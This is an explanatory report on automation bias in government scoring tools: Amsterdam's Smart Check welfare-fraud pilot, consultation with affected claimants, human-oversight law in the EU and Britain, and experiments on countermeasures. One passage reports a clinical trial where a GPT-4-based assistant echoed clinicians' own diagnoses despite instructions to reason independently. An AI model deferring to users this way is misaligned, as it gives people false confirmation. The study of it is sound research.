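In late 2021, city staff presented the model, including the data it used and an analysis of its bias, to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates. They held two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". According to Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, the council objected that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city was using too much personal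 data to find a small number of irregularities, and that it lacked democratic control over its algorithms.

The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This figure understates what the city was looking for, because the model was also meant to flag honest mistakes. But whether finding them justifies scoring every applicant is a question of values, so making the model more accurate would not settle it.

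The city removed age and some other variables, and continued. In May 2022 it tested the model on recent applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
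| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 26% | 44% |

The city chose to judge fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. By the third row, Dutch nationals fared worse, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

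Engineers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who hadn't, and doing the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups nearly disappeared. Men were still at a disadvantage, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the original model's pattern.

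In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, describes precautions against automation bias. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision. Staff also received training and written instructions. But the first employee knew the model had flagged the application, and deferring to the flag could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

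The biases had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. But Open Research Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications because the model had replaced their screening during the pilot.

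Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging people too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have corrected the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

Chance may account for some of the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. If gender made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six. The city called the bias analysis inconclusive in its own evaluation.

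In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city council backed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €535,000.

### What did the consultation achieve?

Open Research Amsterdam writes that citizen participation "played a crucial role". On this reading, the council's advice improved the model, the pilot showed it was still not good enough, and elected politicians who shared the council's concerns stopped it before it could do much damage.

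Critics say the city ignored a warning for 20 months. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, told reporters that her group had opposed the pilot partly because the computer system was discriminatory. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, argued that no adjustment could make the model fair. For example, equalising results for migrants overall could leave migrant women worse off. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, complained that the city told councillors about the pilot in the month it was due to start instead of asking them to decide on it.

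Some of the project's staff drew a different lesson. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved the model, because its members felt too strongly about the welfare system. The Pulitzer Center also quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, who pointed out that the city had gone back to relying on caseworkers its own analysis had found biased. Van der Vliet replied that her group had always called the old system discriminatory.

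The consultation changed the model's inputs, but the test results seem to have ended the project. Groot Wassink explained that he would have found a model with enormous bias "very difficult to justify". If the tests had not revealed the bias, the city might well have extended the pilot despite the council's advice. If the city had taken that advice in March 2022, it would have saved much of the money and spared the applicants in the pilot, but it might never have measured its caseworkers' bias.

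In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) says an evaluation had found that the council was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A successor followed a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city executive appoints the members and must explicitly weigh their advice, but can still reject it. The new council has six weeks to respond to a request, or ten with an extension, whereas the old one took several months to reach its view of Smart Check. The rules also provide an expense allowance, an independent chair, and staff to explain policy and help write the advice. Former members of the old council cannot join, which the city explains as a term limit. The new council therefore gains new people but loses those who have already spent months studying an algorithm.

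### Why consultations fail

The oldest complaint about consultation is that the people consulted lack power. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. *The urban right to AI* places user surveys and one-off consultations in the middle, among the token forms, because the people consulted have no enforceable influence.

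Detroit's facial recognition programme is Pandey and Saxena's main example. The police signed the contract in 2017 without public input, and the city council voted to extend it in 2020 despite long public opposition. At the hearing, the activist Tawana Petty said the city was using racially biased technology against Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. A councillor answered that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that he treated her charge of structural racism as a mere preference, which other people's preferences could outweigh.

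Crime victims are affected people too, and a council can listen to an objection and reject it, so the vote alone doesn't prove that the hearing was a sham. The documents are also weak evidence of what the city's records left out, because Pandey and Saxena's account of the hearing comes from a public radio report. The earlier contract is a clearer failure of consultation, because the police committed the city before anyone could object.

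Petty later described herself as "beyond exhausted". Asking people only once avoids tiring them. In Delgado and colleagues' review, 57 of the 68 projects that asked for people's preferences or values asked only once. But people who are asked only once never learn whether the designers understood them. The disability agency could hold two paid meetings and send claimants its written answers in between, so they can object to the answers without joining a permanent committee.

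Spokespeople can also hide disagreement within their group. *DisaBench* notes that each person experiences disability differently. Some disagreements are easy to settle, as when a deaf claimant wants a text message and a blind one wants a phone call. Others are real conflicts. If the agency stops reviewing lifelong conditions but keeps the same number of reviews, people with fluctuating conditions will face more of them. A panel mostly of people with lifelong conditions might recommend this change unanimously. The agency should report who would gain and who would lose, and leave the choice to someone accountable to both groups.

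Finally, an agency can present attendance as approval. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing", and warn that workshops can become a performance when cities require them before granting a permit. A short listing on Open Research Amsterdam says that the Participation Council gave "valuable input" on Smart Check. It omits the council's request that the city stop, which appears in the website's longer account.

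### Intermediaries and independent bodies

Some practitioners reply that limited participation is still worth having. One told Delgado and colleagues that by "participatory" they often meant two hours, which was "better than nothing". Two hours could be enough to learn about the unopened envelopes. But claimants could end up worse off if an agency launches a tool that it would have hesitated to launch without being able to say it had consulted them. Even a useful consultation may do little for the people who took part. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how American companies involved users in designing office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The products improved, but the users gained little power.

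Professional intermediaries avoid some of these problems. De Troya and colleagues explain that a Dutch municipal ombudsman can investigate independently and that the city must cooperate. Ombudsmen are also paid for the work and don't depend on the agency for their rent, so they can follow a system for years. But they mostly hear from people who complain. A board of academics may have even less contact with claimants. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, which advises the city on algorithms, consists of academic experts. They could check Smart Check's error rates but might not think to ask about a cancelled carer.

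A veto would give claimants the power they lack, but those consulted could use it to block a tool that would help others, such as one that finds underpayments. Sacher and Santow instead recommend both mandatory consultation with the groups most likely to be affected and an independent body that reviews and approves systems before use. Claimants would supply evidence, and the independent body could refuse approval.

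Oakland, California, has a similar arrangement for surveillance technology. The elected city council decides whether to approve a purchase, but by law it must first consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission. It may approve the purchase only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena regard Oakland as the only one of their three cases in which the public gained real control, which they credit to years of organising by residents.

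The commission nevertheless struggled to get information. It had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. A similar body for disability benefits would need paid staff and a right to see the agency's records, including figures on how many claimants lost their payments because they did not reply in time.

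## What does the law require?

An agency that adopts a scoring tool may have separate duties to have a capable person review the tool's output and to consult the people it will be used to score. Legislators have mostly made the first duty more binding than the second. A European agency may well break the law by stopping its caseworkers from overriding a score, but it might not break it by failing to consult claimants.

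### Reviewers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many that help decide who gets a benefit, a job or asylum. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current rule on human oversight. Companies that develop high-risk systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to override any output and to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on the system.

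Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat its mention of automation bias as a duty to display a notice. That might achieve little, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice with no effect should not satisfy Article 14, which requires effective oversight. However, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when a reviewer recognises automation bias.

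Providers also don't control many of the causes of automation bias. A software company can redesign a screen, but the benefits office decides that a caseworker will review thirty files in an afternoon. The office is a "deployer", an organisation that uses the system. Article 26, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It mentions neither automation bias nor the time allowed for each file, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible that deployers must still address the causes they control.

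None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, recruitment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, attributes the outcome partly to intense pressure from industry and Germany.

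Even then, the duties will not apply to some systems. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt. A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk because, for example, it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on such a system too, and that no authority reviews the provider's decision before the system goes on sale. However, the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so it should not cover a fraud score based on a claimant's history.

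### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies and covers simple programs as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An agency might try to avoid this rule by having a caseworker sign every debt.

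The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that lenders made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not have this information. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

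This test concerns the score's influence, so a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. But the court did not say how much influence is enough, and a high rate of confirmed flags would not prove it, since careful reviewers of an accurate program would also confirm most flags. Laux and Ruschemeier add that an organisation could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

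Austria's courts have applied the test to a tool used within a single agency. The public employment service used it to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work from characteristics such as age, gender, health and caring responsibilities, and then sorted them into three groups. Those in the lowest group could not get some expensive training. The data protection authority banned the tool in 2020, citing expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without using their own judgment.

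In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists the safeguards that persuaded the court. Advisers interviewed every jobseeker, could see an explanation of the score and had authority to correct it, and the software could not undo their corrections. Managers could also monitor how often advisers changed scores and intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the scores.

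The court found no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite these guidelines and controls. But most of the safeguards show only what advisers were supposed to do, and advisers with the authority to correct a score may rarely use it. Having advisers decide a sample of cases again without seeing the score would have tested the regulator's argument more directly. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the victory did not revive the tool, because the employment service had already had to delete its data.

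The European Commission has proposed making Article 22, currently a prohibition with limited exceptions, more permissive. EDRi (2026) opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left the proposal out. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks with the European Parliament come next. The existing article remains in force until those talks produce a law.

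### Reviewers under British law

British judges could address automation bias by applying older rules about how public bodies make decisions. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, no court had yet done so.

One rule forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, for instance by following a fixed policy without considering the individual case. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 1970 judgment that quashed a planning minister's refusal of permission to dig for gravel because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. An official who accepts every risk score may similarly be letting the software decide. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, conclude that relying uncritically on an algorithm probably breaks this rule or the related rule against delegating a decision without legal authority, in this case to a software developer.

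Zerilli and colleagues also recommend that where software is clearly better than people at part of a task, agencies should effectively bar staff from interfering with its output. A British agency would probably need legislation to do this for a discretionary decision, because officials who can't depart from an output have no discretion left.

Fettering is less relevant to the woman with the false €1,400 debt, because whether she was overpaid is a question of fact. If her case arose in Britain, she could argue that the caseworker ignored the payslip, which was a relevant consideration, or failed to make reasonable inquiries. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that a court might decide such a case without asking whether automation bias caused the mistake. She could also appeal to a tribunal, which could read the payslip and recalculate the debt. Either route might cancel her debt without changing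 the office's habits.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, organisations can make most significant decisions by automated means alone. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health records used to assess disability benefit claims.

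The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that means. A claimant who proves that a reviewer rubber-stamped a debt may therefore gain the right to a proper human review. In the EU, the same proof could make the decision unlawful from the start.

### Whom must an agency consult?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The current text of *Article 27* lists six things the assessment must contain:

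- how the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms those groups may suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The list does not include consultation, which appears only in the European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's non-binding introduction. Under that recital, organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups "where appropriate". The disability agency that plans 5,000 reviews a year could therefore complete all six parts without learning about the claimant who cancels her carer. The European Parliament had wanted to require deployers to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible. Gill-Pedro notes that critics faulted the final version for not requiring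 meaningful engagement.

The GDPR goes a little further. Article 35(9) requires an organisation assessing a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". An agency can argue that consultation is not appropriate, but it must at least consider the question. The 2026 amendments let agencies reuse relevant parts of this data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment. That could bring claimants' views into both documents, but it could also mean that the second omits harms unrelated to data, such as a deadline two weeks before the claimant's next doctor's appointment.

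In Britain, the public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. The duty does not expressly require consultation, but it can require a public body to investigate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition without finding out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges held that this was not enough, partly because people also make mistakes. So having a human reviewer does not excuse a public body from testing its system for bias.

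British public bodies have no general duty to consult, but any consultation they hold must be fair. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that this means consulting while a proposal can still change, giving people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously considering their answers. In January 2025 the High Court found that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had broken these rules when it consulted on a stricter test of whether illness limits a claimant's ability to work. DWP had not made clear that many claimants would lose money, and it had allowed less than eight weeks for replies. The same rules would apply to a consultation on a scoring tool, although this case was not about software.

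On paper, disabled people have the strongest right to be consulted. Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, in decisions that concern them. The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets these as organisations led by disabled people, so a charity run by non-disabled professionals would not be a substitute.

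The duty is hard to enforce. British courts cannot strike down a decision only because it breaches a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law. The EU has joined the convention, but its highest court has held that the provisions do not have direct effect. The UN committee can consider complaints from individuals in Britain, Canada and Australia, but governments can disregard its conclusions. The United States has signed the convention but has not ratified it.

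### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make decisions about people or produce assessments used in those decisions. Departments complete a questionnaire that rates each system from level I to level IV, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Consulting people outside the government mainly earns a department points toward a lower risk score. Other precautions earn points too, and a department with at least 80% of the available points has its risk score cut by 15%. A department could therefore earn the consultation points by speaking to academics and lawyers but never to an applicant.

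A 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office told US federal agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect people's rights. The April 2025 memorandum that replaced it keeps human oversight and appeals but refers to feedback from "end users and the public". The end user of a fraud-scoring tool may be the caseworker, so an agency could collect feedback without hearing from anyone the tool had flagged. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run many benefit programmes.

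Australia's government accepted the Robodebt inquiry's call for a general law on automated decisions and began consulting on one in November 2024. A narrower privacy reform, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions a computer makes or substantially contributes to. The reform will help researchers and lawyers find such systems, but it does not require an agency to tell a particular claimant that a program flagged her, give her a reviewer or consult anyone.

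### Do these laws make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms' mistakes, although research suggests people do this poorly. The rules can make a faulty system seem safe enough to use. When it fails, the agency and the software company can blame the caseworker who was supposed to catch the mistake.

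Agencies defend automated systems by pointing to their human reviewers, as Sweden's social insurance agency did when journalists found that its model was biased. In Austria, the court found the jobseeker tool lawful because advisers were involved.

The argument for keeping reviewers is that removing them would be worse. Arkansas's nurses could see that people needed more care but could not give it to them, and Australia's aged-care assessors are now in the same position. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, rejected about a third of their tool's "mandatory" labels.

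Both arguments can be right, because they compare review with different alternatives. Suppose an office makes 60 wrongful decisions a year without a tool. The tool alone would make 100, and reviewers would catch 20 of those, leaving 80. If the office is going to use the tool anyway, requiring reviewers prevents 20 wrongful decisions a year. If the office could not have introduced the tool without promising human review, the promise has led to 20 more a year than the office made without the tool.

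Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency would then submit the justification and the evidence for public review and democratic approval. This would answer his objection better than abolishing oversight, though it depends on someone being willing to refuse approval. In the example, the agency would have to compare 80 with 60 before launching the tool.

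### How could a claimant prove that a reviewer merely deferred?

A single decision rarely proves automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, because a careful reviewer can also make a mistake. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions in which reviewers work and the time stamps on their decisions. Kazim and Tomlinson think that data on how often officials depart from a system's prompts are more likely to reveal the problem. The woman with the false debt could ask for several kinds of record:

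| Record | What would suggest deference | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | The caseworker confirmed the debt 20 seconds after opening the file | She had read the file earlier |
| Document log | She never opened the payslip | The screen already showed its contents |
| Written reasons | They repeat the program's wording and ignore the payslip | The office makes staff use a template |
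| Results for the whole office | Caseworkers confirm wrong flags as often as correct ones | The files lack the evidence needed to tell them apart |

The office-wide results would be the most informative. Suppose blind second decisions on 1,000 flagged cases show that 200 flags were wrong. If caseworkers had confirmed 95% of the correct flags and 94% of the wrong ones, their review would have done almost nothing to protect claimants. If they had confirmed only 30% of the wrong flags, the woman would have to show that something went wrong in her own case. Neither result would establish what a particular caseworker was thinking, but under the SCHUFA test she might need to show only that the flag largely determined the outcome.

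Deference is harder to prove when people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment system whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If it selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio falls short of that at 75%. A manager who accepts the list may be deferring to the system, or may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate doesn't prove unfairness.

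The agency also holds most of the evidence. In the EU, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but an organisation may deny having made one. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that denied this and lost in court, because other companies relied substantially on its scores. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has confirmed that this right applies only to automated decisions under Article 22, which can include a score that plays a decisive role in someone else's decision. A claimant may therefore have to show that a score was decisive before she can find out how it worked.

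Once the AI Act's duties apply, deployers of a high-risk system will have to keep its logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, but the minimum is only six months. If a claimant first hears of a debt a year after a caseworker confirmed it, the office may already have deleted the logs that could have served as evidence.

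## What reduces automation bias and its harm?

A legal duty to review automated decisions helps claimants only if reviewers catch mistakes. An agency can train its reviewers, change what they see on the screen or change how the office works. It can also protect claimants from mistakes reviewers still miss. Researchers have mostly tested training and screen design, and mostly on students, doctors and online workers rather than officials.

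### Training

In the second experiment of her NASA report, Skitka put 144 students on the same flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. Over four flights, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Skitka told some crews that they could check the aid's directives against the map and gauges, and others that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about automation bias, the two kinds of error it leads to and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

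| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told they must check and taught about automation bias | 2.59 |

Crews who learned about the bias made about a third fewer commission errors than crews with the standard training, though they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The order to check had no statistically significant effect by itself. Neither did the on-screen reminder or a second crew member.

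The effect of the lesson about bias is less certain, because the crews who received it were also ordered to check. The fair comparison is between 2.59 and 3.31. Skitka reports that difference as significant, but her averages and standard deviations suggest that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

No measure reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. People can check a wrong directive, but nothing prompts them to look when an alert is missing. A caseworker who has learned to doubt flags still has no particular reason to open the unflagged file of someone the office has underpaid.

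The second crew member may have failed to help because each co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. People also tend to try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups as alone. An office that requires two signatures on every debt may gain little if each official relies on the other.

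More recent evidence shows that trained professionals remain vulnerable to automation bias. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from GPT-4o, a language model. Although all had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without fully protecting the physicians.

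### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs force people to think before accepting a recommendation. The simplest requires them to record their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that these designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. However, people often find the most effective designs frustrating.

These designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 participants. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) warns that these designs can make automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts. The pathologists and dermatology physicians in earlier experiments all gave their own answers first, but some still abandoned correct ones.

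Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 clinicians to test whether it matters who assesses a case first, the clinician or a customised version of GPT-4. After both had assessed the case, the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% with only traditional resources. Deciding first therefore showed no advantage over seeing the AI's answer first.

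One reason may be that the AI deferred to the clinicians. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, researchers compared the AI's and clinicians' diagnoses in 58 cases. When the clinician had gone first, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI had been told to reason independently. A caseworker who types her view into such a system may get it back and mistake it for confirmation. To prevent this, an office would have to hide the caseworker's answer from the AI, and the AI's from the caseworker, until both were final.

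Language models also produce long plans and drafts, which are harder to check than a single score. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

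Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often and those who considered changes accepted it most often, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions made feedback less accurate than in the control group. Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that this exercise was the most effective at reducing overreliance is therefore shaky. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination produced no measurable benefit, so an agency should not judge a safeguard by whether its staff find it helpful.

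If caseworkers in a benefits office had to decide before seeing the program's recommendation, they would have to read the whole file, which would use up much of the time the program is meant to save. The office could reserve this step for the decisions that would do the most damage if wrong, such as stopping someone's entire income.

### Explanations

Explanations work best when they make checking easy. Five studies cited in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 participants, found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation such as "Employer reported €2,800 for March and nothing for April" would direct a caseworker to the two payslips that show the €1,400 debt is false, while "Unusual income pattern" would leave her to search the file.

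*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explaining an AI's recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong ones.

People who recognise that a system is faulty may still not know how to correct its output. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that Walter ran with Biermann and Horton. A simple explanation helped more participants notice that an algorithm was biased, but it did not improve their decisions on average. For example, an official who knows that a program is too harsh on migrants still has to work out which migrants' debts are false.

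Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried showing people how biased the AI was. Forty-eight Americans decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal histories the researchers balanced by race and sex. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers invented both the recommendations and the charts.

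The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. But the number of decisions also grew, which could explain most of the fall. If someone is right 60% of the time for both groups, chance will produce an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, but these chance gaps are close to the gaps they measured.

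The charts did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI, which was 59% without them and 57% with them. They lowered the tool's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

Results from the wider research are just as mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Changes such as added explanations helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results may not apply to experienced caseworkers.

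### Showing uncertainty

Warning people about a particular answer has produced a more promising result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models.

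Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both a general accuracy figure and a traffic light, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The warnings may have helped partly because they were good, since three models from different makers had checked each answer. The light would still have been green if all three had made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

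Running three extra models costs little compared with a caseworker's time, but they can find only mistakes that are detectable from the file. If the payslip is in another folder, four models may agree on the same false debt. A model's own confidence is not a reliable check either. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the uncertainty of language models is harder to calculate reliably than that of older prediction systems. Language models can also present invented facts in confident, fluent prose.

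### Accountability and feedback

Holding people accountable for their accuracy can reduce automation bias. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less of it among students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The effect depends on what people are accountable for. Targets for closing files discourage checking, and worry about reputation can lead people to reject good advice.

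Professionals may already have stronger reasons to check automated advice than many study participants do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to check may have caused much of the bias in those experiments. Remedies that work by making participants care may therefore achieve less with officials who already care but are short of time.

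Feedback worked better than explanation in the experiment Walter describes. When participants learned how their past decisions had turned out, they made better decisions and spotted the algorithm's bias more often. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the person stay the same. Caseworkers often work under these conditions. Their office could tell them about successful appeals, though this would leave out everyone who paid without appealing.

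### Time, targets and written reasons

A caseworker cannot use this advice if she has no time to check the program's flags. An office that sends her more flags than she can check must either hire more reviewers or raise the threshold so that the program flags fewer people. This recommendation is based on arithmetic, not on a trial of different caseloads.

The office should also make agreeing with the program take at least as much work as disagreeing. In the experiment on emissions figures, people let more errors stand when correcting them took extra effort. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that officials give reasons for accepting an AI's output in the most serious cases, instead of clicking to approve it. A useful form would ask which document proves the debt, because a reason like "system shows overpayment" only repeats the flag. Staff could still paste in a stock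 phrase or have a language model write the reason, so a manager would have to read a sample of the responses.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an official's career should not suffer if overriding a system makes her miss a speed target. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) considers people who must approve many steps taken by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It recommends rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their ability to do the work themselves. A benefits office could preserve that ability by giving every caseworker some files without the program's output. All of these proposals are plausible, but they rest on argument and on research in other settings.

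Managers could also look for reviewers who never override the program, which *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* treats as evidence that oversight is not meaningful. But a reviewer who has handled few files may have had no errors to correct. If 2% of flags are wrong, a perfect reviewer who handles 50 flags has more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing to override.

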